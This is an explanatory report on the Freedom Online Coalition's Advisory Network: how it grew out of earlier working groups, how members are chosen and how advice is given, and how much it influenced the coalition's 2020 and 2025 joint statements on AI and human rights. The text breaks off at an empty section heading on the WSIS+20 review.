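# The Freedom Online Coalition's Advisory Network: members, advice and influence

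## From working groups to a standing advisory body, 2011 to 2018

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. The Nigerian organisation Media Rights Agenda put its size at 41 countries in 2026. Its members hold that people have the same rights online as offline, and they focus mostly on free expression, association, assembly and privacy. Since 2018 the coalition has also had an Advisory Network of up to 30 unpaid outsiders from digital-rights organisations, companies, universities and technical bodies, who advise the governments on their joint work.

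The Dutch foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, launched the Freedom Online Coalition at a conference in The Hague in December 2011, where Hillary Clinton, then the US secretary of state, gave keynote remarks. Arab Spring protesters had organised on social media that year, and authoritarian governments had responded by censoring posts, watching users or closing platforms. *Looking Back to Move Ahead* (2016), the report of the coalition's five-year review, counts fifteen governments that endorsed the founding declaration at the meeting or soon after. Eight European countries, Canada and the United States made up two-thirds of the group. The rest were Ghana, Kenya, the Maldives, Mexico and Mongolia.

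### What the members can do together

Members of the Freedom Online Coalition hold conferences, coordinate their positions at bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council and UNESCO, and publish joint statements. Any member can propose a statement on the coalition's mailing list. The others comment on a draft, and the final text passes under a silence procedure unless a government objects before a deadline. The coalition's *Nairobi Terms of Reference* of 2012 included the same procedure for other joint action, such as a shared diplomatic protest.

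A single objection can therefore hold up a text, which may be one reason the statements so rarely name anyone. *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that up to late 2022 the coalition as a whole had singled out a country only once, in a 2013 statement against Vietnam's internet Decree 72. That statement caused an argument among members, some of whom feared it would harm their own diplomatic relations.

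None of this is binding. The coalition is not a legal entity, its members join voluntarily and owe no fees, and its joint statements have no legal force. Since 2017 the members have had a procedure for expelling a government, but it also depends on nobody objecting, and they had never used it when DFRLab wrote. A statement does give other people wording they can cite, as Thomas Fitschen, a German ambassador, argued in December 2017 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly conference on internet policy. In the same session, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017* (2017), a participant from Kenya gave the example of campaigners there who had pointed to the country's membership when they pressed the government to keep the internet on during that year's elections.

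One government chairs the coalition for a year at a time and usually hosts its conference, though the post was vacant in 2017. The Steering Committee, a smaller group of members, helps the Chair and carries work over from one year to the next. The coalition created it in 2014 as the Friends of the Chair and later renamed it, according to a footnote in the coalition's *FOC AN Terms of Reference* (2024). The Support Unit, a secretariat that dates from January 2014, runs the mailing list, prepares meetings and publishes the statements. Global Partners Digital, a London company that also does its own work on digital rights, provides the staff, and some member governments pay for them through voluntary grants. DFRLab reported a complaint that this arrangement gives one advocacy organisation more influence than its peers.

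### How outsiders took part before 2018

Officials were in the minority at each of the coalition's first five conferences. Their share was lowest in Nairobi in 2012, at 19 per cent of 359 participants, and highest in Tallinn in 2014, at 47 per cent of 400. However, the host government controlled the programme and decided how much outsiders could shape it. In Tunis in 2013, a committee of NGOs suggested topics and speakers. Estonia gave outsiders a larger role. Over four months, its foreign ministry, the Estonian e-Governance Academy and the NGO Freedom House led other NGOs, companies and governments in drafting recommendations, which the coalition's members adopted as the Tallinn Agenda.

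The coalition set up working groups to keep such contacts going between conferences. Members decided on three groups after the Tunis conference of June 2013, but the groups seem to have started work in 2014. At the Internet Governance Forum in October 2013, a coalition speaker was still describing three strands of work that the governments were "looking at creating". *WG 1*, a report by Donahoe, Knodel and colleagues on their own group, dates that group's establishment to the summer of 2014.

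Each group had up to 15 selected members from civil society, universities, companies and interested governments. An official and an outsider co-chaired it. In mid-2016 the line-up was as follows.

| Working group | Subject | Co-chairs | Other governments taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Internet Free and Secure | Human rights in cybersecurity policy | Netherlands; Matthew Shears | Canada, United States |
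| Digital Development and Openness | The rule of law online | Sweden; Katrin Nyman-Metcalf | Germany, Latvia, Moldova, United States |
| Privacy and Transparency Online | Dealings between governments and technology companies | United Kingdom; Katharine Kendrick | Germany, Sweden, United States |

The cybersecurity group worked mostly by email and decided by consensus, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *WG 1* page. Its members agreed on a definition of cybersecurity that makes the security of persons the goal, alongside the usual protection of information and systems. In October 2016 they launched recommendations for cybersecurity policy that respects human rights, and the coalition issued a statement of support. But DFRLab found that the governments' lack of action on the recommendations left some civil-society participants disillusioned with the coalition as a whole. Supporting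 the text required little of the governments, and they had no obligation to say what they would do next.

### Susan Morgan's evaluation

An outside evaluator, the London consultant Susan Morgan, had already heard much the same complaint. At the Mongolia conference in May 2015, the members began a strategic review led by Britain and the United States, and the review group commissioned a report from Morgan. She had been the first executive director of the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights organisations. The review group had no editorial control over her report.

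*Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means* (Morgan 2016) draws on 30 interviews, held from September 2015 to January 2016, with ten government representatives, seven people from civil society, four from companies, three academics and six internet-freedom experts who were not then involved in the coalition's work. Morgan also put her questions to a group of 14 non-government participants at the Internet Governance Forum in Brazil, and compared the coalition with five similar organisations. She chose the officials and working-group members from names the coalition supplied, and considered the sample too small to give percentages by type of respondent. Her figures are best read as the opinions of people who mostly knew the coalition well.

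The people Morgan interviewed wanted the coalition to work out what it was for. Most complained that it had few concrete results. Officials most valued the private diplomacy, which outsiders could not see, so secrecy rather than inactivity may explain some of the disappointment, but not all of it. In 2013 Edward Snowden had revealed surveillance by the intelligence agencies of the United States and Britain, both founding members. Officials told Morgan that it was difficult to define the coalition's work after that, while other interviewees were more likely to talk about hypocrisy.

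Of the 30 interviewees, who came from inside and outside government, 22 preferred a government-only coalition, two wanted to admit other stakeholders as full members, and six had no view. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the chance to work with others in the working groups as the most important of eight activities, at 4.38, and joint statements as the least important, at 3.43. Company representatives gave the statements only 2.75. Yet working-group members did not know what became of their output. Lucy Purdon of the Institute for Human Rights and Business saw "a kind of disconnect" between the groups and the Chair. Rebecca MacKinnon, director of the research project Ranking Digital Rights, had seen the groups suggest good practices but had seen no sign of a government adopting them.

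Morgan recommended that membership remain limited to governments for the time being, and that the coalition revisit the question in two to four years. She wanted the coalition to write the working groups into its governance, so that members would have to consider and respond to the groups' work, and to give each group an outside liaison with the governments. Her most demanding proposals were that outsiders be able to raise concerns about a particular government's conduct, which that government would have to answer, and that the coalition eventually review every member's record. She also called for clearer aims, steadier funding and more openness about the diplomacy.

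### From Costa Rica to Stockholm

The governments accepted part of this and softened the rest. At their conference in San José, Costa Rica, in October 2016, they presented the results of the review and a work plan. The review group recommended seven steps, including a mechanism to link non-government stakeholders to the coalition's main activities. On accountability, the group proposed only to explore an internal channel for members to raise concerns about one another. In her *Remarks to the Freedom Online Conference opening session* (2016), published by Consent of the Networked, MacKinnon welcomed the clearer statement of purpose, listed the mechanisms that Morgan had proposed, and told the governments that "internet freedom starts at home".

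A survey of the members helps to explain their caution. Almost all of the 30 governments replied, and they ranked the working groups fourth, behind the annual meeting, the shaping of global norms and diplomatic coordination. Morgan's ten officials had ranked the groups first, but that is a small sample. In the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes (2016) of a meeting on 16 October, members also noted how much support the groups needed from the Support Unit and the co-chairs. They referred the groups' future to a team that would rewrite the coalition's terms of reference, and set the Stockholm Internet Forum, the following May, as the final date for the groups' mandates.

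In Costa Rica, then, the members committed to some stronger mechanism but did not settle its design. On 16 May 2017 they adopted the Stockholm Terms of Reference, which named the Advisory Network and gave it a mandate. The working groups' mandates ended that month. The idea was still vague. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes (2017), outsiders at a consultation in Stockholm asked what the coalition hoped to gain from the network and what part the network's members could expect to play.

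The Freedom Online Coalition's *Advisory Network* page traces the priority to Costa Rica, while its *Factsheet* (2019) traces it to the Stockholm terms. Both were steps towards the network, but it had no members until 2018, the year the factsheet gives for the network's establishment.

The network also differed from the working groups. Each group had a single subject, included governments and wrote its own reports. The network has no government members or fixed subject, and it advises on the coalition's own business, either on request or unprompted. At the public launch in Geneva on 20 December 2017, a German official said that the old groups' work had connected only indirectly with the coalition's, whereas the network could comment while governments were still drafting. Shears added that outsiders could now propose topics for joint statements, which they had no way to do before. Morgan had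 asked the coalition to tie the working groups into its governance, but the coalition let them lapse and tied in the new network instead.

Her channel for complaints was less successful. At the launch, the director of a Mexican civil-society network asked whether the advisers would have a role when a member government failed to meet its responsibilities. A panellist replied that they could raise concerns, but the governments would decide.

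### Choosing the first cohort

The Friends of the Chair created a Chartering Group to set up the network. Its members were three governments, Costa Rica, Finland and Germany, and two former working-group co-chairs, Shears and Kendrick. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Call #9* (2017) minutes show the group already working on draft terms of reference in early October. The group invited public comments until 5 November through the Coalition's notice, *FOC Launches Consultation on FOC Advisory Network Terms of Reference*, then revised the draft. Some respondents worried that the governments would end up dealing with the network's co-chairs rather than the whole network. Shears and Kendrick, the planned interim co-chairs, promised at the launch to act as facilitators, and Kendrick said that the network would not be a gatekeeper for other groups wanting to reach the governments.

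The network's size had not been settled at that point. Kendrick told the Geneva audience that there would be 20 members, and Shears said up to 25. Applications closed on 11 January 2018, and only people outside government could apply. The Chartering Group also selected the members, so governments held three of the five seats on the panel that chose their advisers. The panel chose from 60 applications, according to the coalition's *Membership of FOC Advisory Network Announced*. It looked for relevant expertise, commitment to the coalition's values, and a balance of stakeholder groups, genders and regions. The coalition had also encouraged applications from developing countries.

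The final number of members was 30, an increase that the coalition attributed to inclusivity and diversity. Shears and Kendrick kept their places, which left 28 for the applicants, or nearly one place for every two applications. Under the Freedom Online Coalition's terms of reference for the network (2018), members served unpaid, renewable two-year terms, with help towards travel costs if funds allowed.

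The coalition's announcement did not break down the appointments by sector or region, but the appointees' professional backgrounds varied considerably. Kendrick was international public policy manager at Airbnb, and Shears was an independent consultant who sat on the board of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, as Digital Watch's *Protecting human rights online* (2017) noted. Two seats went to the heads of Nigerian organisations. ITRealms (2018) reported the appointment of 'Gbenga Sesan, founder of the digital-rights and inclusion group Paradigm Initiative, and Media Rights Agenda announced the appointment of its executive director, Edetaen Ojo, in *MRA Executive Director Appointed Member of Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network*.

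## How advice was given and received, 2018 to 2023

The 30 people who joined the Advisory Network in March 2018 could advise the governments unprompted ("proactive" advice, in the coalition's terms) or on request ("reactive" advice). The network's terms of reference of January 2018 set out the procedure for both. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2026) retains the main clauses of that procedure and the rule that members are unpaid volunteers.

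### The advice procedure

Under the Freedom Online Coalition's 2018 terms, the network may send proactive advice in writing at any time, once its members reach consensus. This can be difficult because the members include both technology companies and campaigners who criticise them. A member who fails to persuade the others may still raise a point individually when the network meets the governments.

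A request from the governments must state the question, its scope, the kind of input they want and a deadline. The network replies in writing through the Support Unit, with a short text or comments on a draft. It can send a joint reply or pass on its members' individual comments. Consensus therefore seems optional for these replies, although the Freedom Online Coalition's website describes both kinds of advice as consensus-based. A single government can also ask the network for quick, informal feedback.

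Advice is public unless the network or the Steering Committee decides otherwise, but advice on matters the coalition treats as internal must stay confidential. That rule presumably covers unfinished joint statements, which may be why the network's comments on them are hard to find.

The network's members elect up to three co-chairs for renewable one-year terms. The co-chairs run the calls and gather the members' views, and should be neutral facilitators. They should also come from different regions and stakeholder groups, but two of the three for 2021 worked for large technology companies: Bernard Shen at Microsoft and Emilar Gandhi at Facebook. The third was Elonnai Hickok, whom the Freedom Online Coalition (2021) listed as an independent expert in its November 2020 minutes. The 2018 terms also provided for quarterly calls between the network and the governments, which the co-chairs managed.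 The Freedom Online Coalition's 2024 revision replaced these with joint meetings of no fixed frequency, and the 2026 text keeps that change.

In return, the coalition must acknowledge any advice within two working days, give it "due consideration" and report the outcome within a reasonable time. The terms do not define due consideration or require reasons, so the governments could comply by reporting that they had discussed the advice and would do nothing. These commitments still went further than any the working groups had.

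### What the network may do, and what only governments may do

The coalition's terms of reference give the network a limited role in joint statements. The current terms replaced the Stockholm terms in 2023, after consultations with the members and the network, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Documents* page. Under the 2023 terms, the network may propose a subject for a joint statement by sending a written justification to the Chair or the Support Unit. The Chair then decides whether to go ahead, and a government writes the draft.

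When a government proposes the subject, the network "may be offered" a chance to comment, "if appropriate and practical". Under the network's own terms, it "will be offered" one, although the 2024 and 2026 versions of those terms cite the weaker clause as their authority. If a Chair left it out, the network could therefore cite its own terms in a complaint, but the Chair could cite the weaker clause in response.

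The Steering Committee may also tell the network that a country has applied to join and ask what the network's members know about that country's human rights record, but it does not have to. The terms give the network no role in reviewing an existing member country's conduct, and only the Chair or the Steering Committee can start such a review.

The network has no vote or veto, so it can neither block a coalition statement nor force the coalition to issue one. Only a member government can break a silence procedure, which typically lasts fifteen days. If a proposal fails, the Steering Committee can put it to a secret vote in which only governments take part.

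### How the governments handled the first advice

The network submitted its first proactive advice in 2018, ahead of a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. That October, the coalition issued a joint statement on the conference, encouraging other governments to involve non-government human rights experts in their preparations. On its documents page, the coalition presents the statement as following from the advice. This is the clearest early case of advice leading to a result, though the request was modest and matched what the coalition's members already said they supported.

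The network tried again nearly two years later, in June 2020, when it offered to hold a learning call, a kind of online briefing, on content regulation, the rule of law, funding and the health of internet freedom. According to the minutes of that month's strategy meeting (Freedom Online Coalition, 2021), the Netherlands and Sweden were interested, while the United States and Germany asked whether the network wanted to educate them or to obtain commitments. The Support Unit told members that responding to proactive advice was good practice if nobody objected, although the network's terms already required a response. The unit agreed to send an acknowledgement and thanks.

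Members planned to discuss the offer further at a joint meeting with the network on 2 July. Four weeks later, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #4* (2021), they were still asking for more information. The minutes of the coalition's next four meetings, from August to November, do not mention the offer again. The governments may have replied in private, but the minutes contain no sign of the outcome report promised in the terms.

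The network had more success in August 2020, when its members suggested a task force to follow up the nine recommendations in the coalition's statement on digital inclusion. Germany and Finland supported the idea at once (Freedom Online Coalition, *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #5*, 2021), and the coalition lists a Task Force on Digital Equality among its bodies from 2021 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2021). The members brought a concept note that built on a statement the governments had already adopted, which probably made the proposal easier to accept than an open-ended briefing.

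Much of the network's other work was routine. It helped develop the workshops at the conferences in Berlin in 2018 and Accra in 2020, and it commented on the coalition's yearly programmes. The coalition credits it with contributing to statements on civic space, COVID-19 and disinformation. The network's later proactive advice was fuller. Its *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, set out concerns about the substance and procedure of the negotiations, followed by recommendations for the governments.

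The membership changed slowly. In March 2020, 25 of the 30 members renewed their terms, and five newcomers won places from more than 30 applications. Seven more joined 23 serving members in March 2022 to form the third cohort, according to Media Rights Agenda's *FOC Admits New Members to Its 2022-2024 Advisory Network Cohort* (2022). They included Allie Funk of Freedom House, Helen Harris of Amazon and Mehwish Ansari of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. The network's serving members chose the new members in consultation with the Friends of the Chair, whereas governments had held most of the seats on the panel that chose the first cohort.

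### The 2020 statement on artificial intelligence

The coalition launched its Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights on 5 November 2020. The statement is a useful test of how far an outsider can trace the network's advice. Canada led the drafting through the Task Force on AI and Human Rights (TFAIR), which included governments, companies, academics and civil society. The task force "held the pen", according to the coalition's *Task Force on AI and Human Rights* page.

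In the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the then 32 members expressed particular concern about two uses of AI by repressive governments: remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and automated content moderation. They called on states to:

- oppose AI for repressive and authoritarian purposes, and refrain from using it that way themselves;
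- avoid arbitrary or unlawful interference in online platforms;
- assess the risks to human rights before public bodies deploy an AI system, and keep assessing them while it is in use;
- provide an effective remedy when somebody alleges a violation;
- involve civil society and other outsiders in setting norms and standards for AI.

The statement sets out less for companies to do, and mostly relies on governments to encourage it. States should encourage companies to follow the UN and OECD guidelines on responsible business conduct. They should also promote more openness about how companies use people's data to refine AI systems, when automated systems remove or demote posts, and how users can appeal. Companies that build or run AI for public bodies should protect human rights through due diligence and impact assessments. Both states and companies should work towards giving researchers access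 to appropriate data, with safeguards for privacy and intellectual property.

The wording leaves governments considerable discretion, because they agreed only to "work towards" these actions and did not call for a ban or moratorium on facial recognition. Many of the objections concern "arbitrary or unlawful" use, which few governments would admit to.

The network's influence is clearest at the start. On 29 April 2020, a few days after the task force's introductory call, Canada reported that the group would focus on facial recognition and content moderation "following FOC-AN's recommendations", according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #2* (2021). Both subjects remained in the final text. They were prominent issues in 2020, so the governments might have chosen them anyway, but the coalition credited the network.

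Members of the network then helped brief the drafters. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #3* (2021) name Hickok, Shen and Mallory Knodel, another co-chair at the time, as the presenters of a facial recognition session planned for June. In July, Hickok and Shen were due to introduce the two subjects at a workshop where civil-society groups could comment before the drafting began. An online consultation stayed open until 14 August.

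Canada planned to circulate a first draft on 2 September. By the end of that month, it was combining comments from the governments, the task force, the network and outside experts, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #6* (2021). The silence procedure ran from 26 October to 5 November, the day of the launch, according to the coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #7* (2021).

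The public record does not include the network's comments, a formal request for them or a report on what the governments did with them. Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the network asked for stronger language on facial recognition or which sentences its members changed. Some members may also have worked through the task force rather than the network, which makes the two groups' contributions hard to separate. The coalition credits only the task force on its documents page.

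Canada told other members in November 2020 that the Nigeria Network of NGOs had cited the statement in a parliamentary brief on AI. Three years later the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman said that the statement "still holds up", even though the coalition had written it two years before generative AI reached the public. He credited the online classes that Canada had organised for officials, with teachers from universities, companies and NGOs. At least part of the network's contribution was therefore teaching, which the United States and Germany had asked about in June 2020.

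### Judgements on the coalition

People close to the coalition assessed it in two public discussions, in December 2022 and October 2023. The speakers in the Atlantic Council's *Can the Freedom Online Coalition live up to its potential?* were Tatiana Tropina, a cybersecurity scholar at Leiden University and the network's incoming co-chair; Jason Pielemeier, head of the Global Network Initiative and a network member; and Katherine Maher, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation. All three wanted the coalition to succeed but had serious complaints.

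Tropina said the coalition wrote strong documents but seemed to forget them, and that earlier work "gets dusted and binned" when a new statement comes out. In her experience, one department of a member government would promote the coalition's position at an internet-governance meeting while another contradicted it elsewhere, and some officials had never heard of the coalition. She also thought the coalition's language was weakening. It had defended multistakeholder internet governance, in which governments share decisions with others, in older texts, but newer ones often referred only to multistakeholder cooperation.

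Pielemeier, who had handled the coalition for the US State Department from 2014 to 2017, gave an example of a better approach. After the Snowden revelations, the old working group on privacy had persuaded senior US justice and intelligence officials to answer its questions in a private video conference. The Dutch and British governments arranged similar exchanges. Then priorities changed and the practice lapsed. The moderator, Jochai Ben-Avie, said that he had reduced Mozilla's involvement when he worked at the browser maker, and that companies needed to see tangible progress.

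The speakers disagreed about whether the coalition should grow. Tropina and Maher wanted its 34 members to sort out their purpose and their own conduct before admitting many more. Tropina warned that sixty governments might be unable to agree on any statement. Pielemeier was more open to involving governments with mixed records, perhaps as observers, because network members from underrepresented regions had told colleagues that this would help them press those governments at home.

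Officials accepted some of these criticisms in a session at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Leveraging the FOC at International Organizations* (2023). Allison Peters of the US State Department, which chaired the coalition that year, said that every member struggled to connect its human rights staff with its cyber and digital staff. She also said the coalition had low visibility and too few members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. In its defence, she cited its new principles on government use of surveillance technology and its coordination during the UN cybercrime treaty talks.

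Noorman, whose government was about to take over as Chair, promised to seek more members from those regions, but without turning the coalition into a copy of the UN, with "impossible negotiations". A Canadian official said that governments did not naturally want to consult, so they had to plan for it from the beginning, and that they should offer outsiders something useful in return. Verónica Ferrari of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network member, said some of her organisation's staff could not attend because of visa problems. None of the officials responded to that point.

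### Judgements on the network

The same people were much more positive about the network. Pielemeier called it a valuable sounding board and said that, on the whole, it had "a pretty good relationship" with the governments. He thought its main limit was the cap on membership, since 30 people could not represent everyone with a stake in the coalition's work.

Tropina said a lot depended on the government in the chair. Canada had kept communication open and regular in 2022, and the network had become more active as a result. She also warned that the network's existence lends legitimacy to the coalition's statements, and that for this purpose "it doesn't have to be active". She did not think this described the network at the time.

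In Kyoto, Adeboye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative, another member, praised how rigorously the governments and the network developed statements together. Peters said that the United States had brought the network's views into its coordination on the cybercrime treaty and on UNESCO's guidance for digital platforms. Ferrari, asked about the benefits of such collaboration, chose the coalition's 2020 statement on cybersecurity, which drew on recommendations from one of the old working groups. Ten governments cited that statement in UN talks the same month, but its success shows little about the network.

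This praise should be discounted somewhat. Almost everyone who assessed the network at the two events either sat on it or represented a government it advised, and no speaker named a government that had changed its position because of the network's advice. The discussions were no substitute for an outside evaluation like Susan Morgan's.

Peters also said that the coalition needed the network to hold governments to account. The network had been trying to work out how to do this since at least April 2020, when it discussed accountability mechanisms for member governments on its monthly call. Accountability was on the agenda again when the network met in San José in June 2023, according to the Freedom Online Coalition (2023). The terms the governments adopted that year allow them to hold peer-learning sessions on how well they are meeting their responsibilities. The governments must issue a public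 statement afterwards, but the minutes stay private unless they decide otherwise. The terms do not give the network a seat at the sessions.

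## A disputed selection and the work on AI, 2024 and 2025

In spring 2024 the Advisory Network received 83 applications for six seats in the cohort serving until 2026, or about 14 per seat, compared with about two in 2018. About 70 per cent of applications came from civil society and 80 per cent from the global South, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *Steering Committee Meeting #4* (2024). An election committee of serving network members scored the applications and chose six candidates, four of them from organisations based in the global North.

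If the other two came from the South, roughly one southern applicant in 33 succeeded, compared with one northern applicant in four. The minutes do not include the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the southern applications were weaker or the scoring favoured well-established northern groups. The election committee did spread its choices across sectors, selecting three candidates from civil society and one each from business, academia and the technical community.

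### The governments object

The Support Unit presented the result to the Steering Committee on 8 May. Several governments were concerned about the balance of regions and stakeholder groups, and some wanted to talk to the network before accepting anybody. A silence procedure began on 9 May and was to give governments five working days to object. At least one government, which the minutes do not identify, objected that day.

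The election committee could say that it had followed the rules. The Support Unit told the governments that the network's terms encouraged balance but did not clearly require putting it ahead of the quality of an application. The governments also had a reasonable case, because the Netherlands, which chaired the coalition that year, was trying to recruit members in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, and a mostly northern intake of advisers would not have helped.

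But the objection also raised the question of who chooses the advisers. The network is supposed to be independent of the governments, and a government that can reject its candidates could use that power to keep out critics. Nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone did so here. Still, when the network's members met in Geneva on 30 May, they discussed their independence and stressed the need for openness about how the network makes decisions.

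By then the two sides had mostly settled the matter. The Netherlands and other Steering Committee members, including the United States, Britain, Estonia, Germany and Canada, had met the network's co-chairs. The network had also held a call with the Dutch Chair, and the network members who took part agreed that the result should stand. As the Freedom Online Coalition (2024) reported from Geneva, the committee could approve the list, reopen it or end the process with no new members. The governments gave way and approved all six candidates, on condition that the committee and the network jointly review the network's terms of reference, which gave the governments a say in the rules for the next selection. By 26 June the six were going through their induction.

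### The 2024 to 2026 cohort

The newcomers joined 24 continuing members. The Freedom Online Coalition (2024) named the newcomers as Katharine Millar of the London School of Economics, the independent researcher Avri Doria, and representatives of Salesforce, Internews, Tech Global Institute and DFRLab. DFRLab had earlier published one of the more critical accounts of the coalition, so the selection did include at least one critic.

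By March 2026 the Freedom Online Coalition listed 29 Advisory Network members on its website. Fifteen represented rights groups, research bodies and other non-profit organisations, including Access Now, Article 19, Freedom House, the Association for Progressive Communications, Derechos Digitales, Paradigm Initiative and the Wikimedia Foundation. Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce each had a seat. Nine people sat as individuals, and the coalition gave no organisation for the other two members.

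Companies were therefore a small minority, and they did not always attend meetings. Twenty-one network members went to the coalition's meeting in The Hague in October 2024, and Denmark later asked why none were from the private sector, according to the coalition's minutes, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #10 2024* (2024).

### A request for advice and a statement on government AI

The new cohort inherited a request for advice on AI governance, which the Netherlands had made in June 2024, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #5 2024* (2024). The Netherlands suggested two subjects: the part on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members were still negotiating, and a forthcoming report by the UN's advisory body on AI.

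No reply appears to be public, and the Steering Committee's minutes from July to November do not mention one. The network may have answered privately. Its members had already raised AI at a joint meeting with the governments on 31 May, where they asked that the compact recognise that AI is embedded in the internet and makes existing forms of repression worse. The Netherlands said it would revise its negotiating proposals after that discussion. UN members adopted the compact in September, so the network had about three months after the Dutch request to influence it.

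The governments were also working on a legally non-binding pledge, proposed by the United States, on how governments develop, buy and use AI systems, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *Steering Committee Meeting #7* (2023). The United States hoped to publish it at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Britain had to check whether the idea was feasible. The Netherlands wanted the non-government members of TFAIR, the coalition's AI task force, to be involved.

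The United States missed its target by almost a year. The coalition did not open a first draft for comment until July 2024, when it gave the governments and the network until 19 August to respond, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #7 2024* (2024). The minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #8 2024* (2024) show that the "pledge" had become a "joint statement" by the end of August. These minutes give no reason for the change, but a statement presumably commits a government to less than a pledge does.

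The coalition announced the Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies at an event in New York in September. The network had a formal chance to comment on the text, as its terms promise. The minutes do not show whether it commented or whether any comment changed the wording.

### TFAIR and the 2025 statement

TFAIR is separate from the network. In 2024 Germany led it jointly with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a non-government organisation that works on laws affecting civil society. The Netherlands joined them for 2025. ICNL's representative, Zach Lampell, co-chaired the task force and was also a member of the network.

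The task force had drafted a statement on AI governance by June 2024. The United States worried about releasing it during the talks on the compact, and Germany agreed it was better to wait. The Steering Committee's minutes for the following months do not record its publication. In 2025 the task force's leaders turned to updating the coalition's 2020 statement on AI and human rights.

The Netherlands told other governments that AI and its risks had developed quickly in five years, and that geopolitical pressure had grown. Comments on the initial draft were due on 14 May, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #4 2025* (2025). Two weeks later the leaders were preparing another version for line-by-line edits. They also planned that, if the governments could not agree, the Netherlands would collect signatures from those willing to support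 the text, according to the minutes of the coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #5 2025* (2025).

This had become normal. Estonia, the Chair for 2025, told the committee in June that governments had broken the silence procedure on every recent statement, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #6 2025* (2025). Without consensus, the coalition can publish a text only on behalf of the governments that sign it.

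The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) is much broader than its predecessor, which focused on facial recognition and automated content moderation. Its firmest commitment is against building, using or exporting AI systems that could foreseeably weaken human rights. It calls for safeguards in high-risk settings, including risk assessments and meaningful human oversight where appropriate. It also calls on governments to encourage companies, and where appropriate require them, to check for human rights risks throughout a system's life. Under the statement, companies should also be able to show that they can reverse or switch off a system that causes unforeseen harm.

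Other passages cover subjects far from repression. The signatories want AI models that work in local languages, protection for independent artists' intellectual property, and closer study of AI's energy use and emissions. They address AI-made intimate images and other abuse of women and girls. They also ask that the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI include human rights, and they welcome the Council of Europe's AI convention, which did not exist in 2020.

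Much of the wording is still weak. Governments are to "explore" shared reporting of AI misuse and legal routes to a remedy. The ban on harmful systems covers "arbitrary and unlawful surveillance", a qualification that leaves each government room to defend its own practices. The statement does not mention facial recognition, biometric identification or content moderation by name, so it is less specific than the 2020 text on the subjects the network had recommended.

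### Who signed and who drafted

Twenty-one countries had endorsed the statement when the coalition launched it at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway on 25 June 2025. That was half of the coalition's 42 members, though Germany's cyber ambassador, Maria Adebahr, thought it was a majority. Twenty-four members have now endorsed it, as has Taiwan, an observer. They include Finland, Denmark and Sweden, which were still going through internal procedures two days before the launch. Ghana, which said it was doing the same, has not signed, although the head of its cybersecurity authority spoke at the launch. No other African member has signed, nor has the United States, which led the previous year's AI statement.

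All 32 members at the time supported the 2020 statement. The update is more detailed, but fewer governments support it, and campaigners in Ghana or Kenya cannot cite it as a promise by their national government.

The network received generous credit for its work on the statement. In the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025), the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman said that its members played an "extremely important meaningful role in strengthening the statement". He mentioned in-person meetings, including one at a conference that February, but did not name a passage that the network had changed. ICNL wrote in *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) that it had contributed substantively to the text and helped to build consensus among governments. ICNL has an interest in saying so, but as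 a co-chair of the task force it was in a position to do both.

Lampell's work as co-chair was not formal network advice, however, because a task force co-chair drafts alongside governments and does not need the other network members' approval. In late May the Support Unit gave three examples of the network's advice that year, none of them about AI: the UN's information-society review, the Commission on the Status of Women and undersea cables. The network probably contributed to the statement through comments on drafts and through people like Lampell.

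People outside these bodies had less access. At the launch, Carlos Vera of IGF Ecuador asked for a way to comment on and sign the statement. Lampell promised to raise the idea with the task force the next day. In 2020, the coalition had held an online consultation before it started drafting.

Governments disagreed about how far network members should go in drafting statements. In October 2024 Canada was working with members of the network on a statement about non-government participation at the UN. The United States supported the substance but called the arrangement unconventional and feared it would set a precedent. The Netherlands replied that precedents already existed, including a recent statement on technical standards. Canada thought joint drafting gave the text more legitimacy. The Support Unit said the coalition's terms were ambiguous about what individual network members could do.

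A month later the unit described the text as a statement by governments, with Canada responsible for edits and objections. The coalition issued it on 18 December, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement* (2024). Network members had helped to write it but are not named in it, so their influence is hard to see even where it was probably considerable.

### Testing influence on the WSIS+20 review

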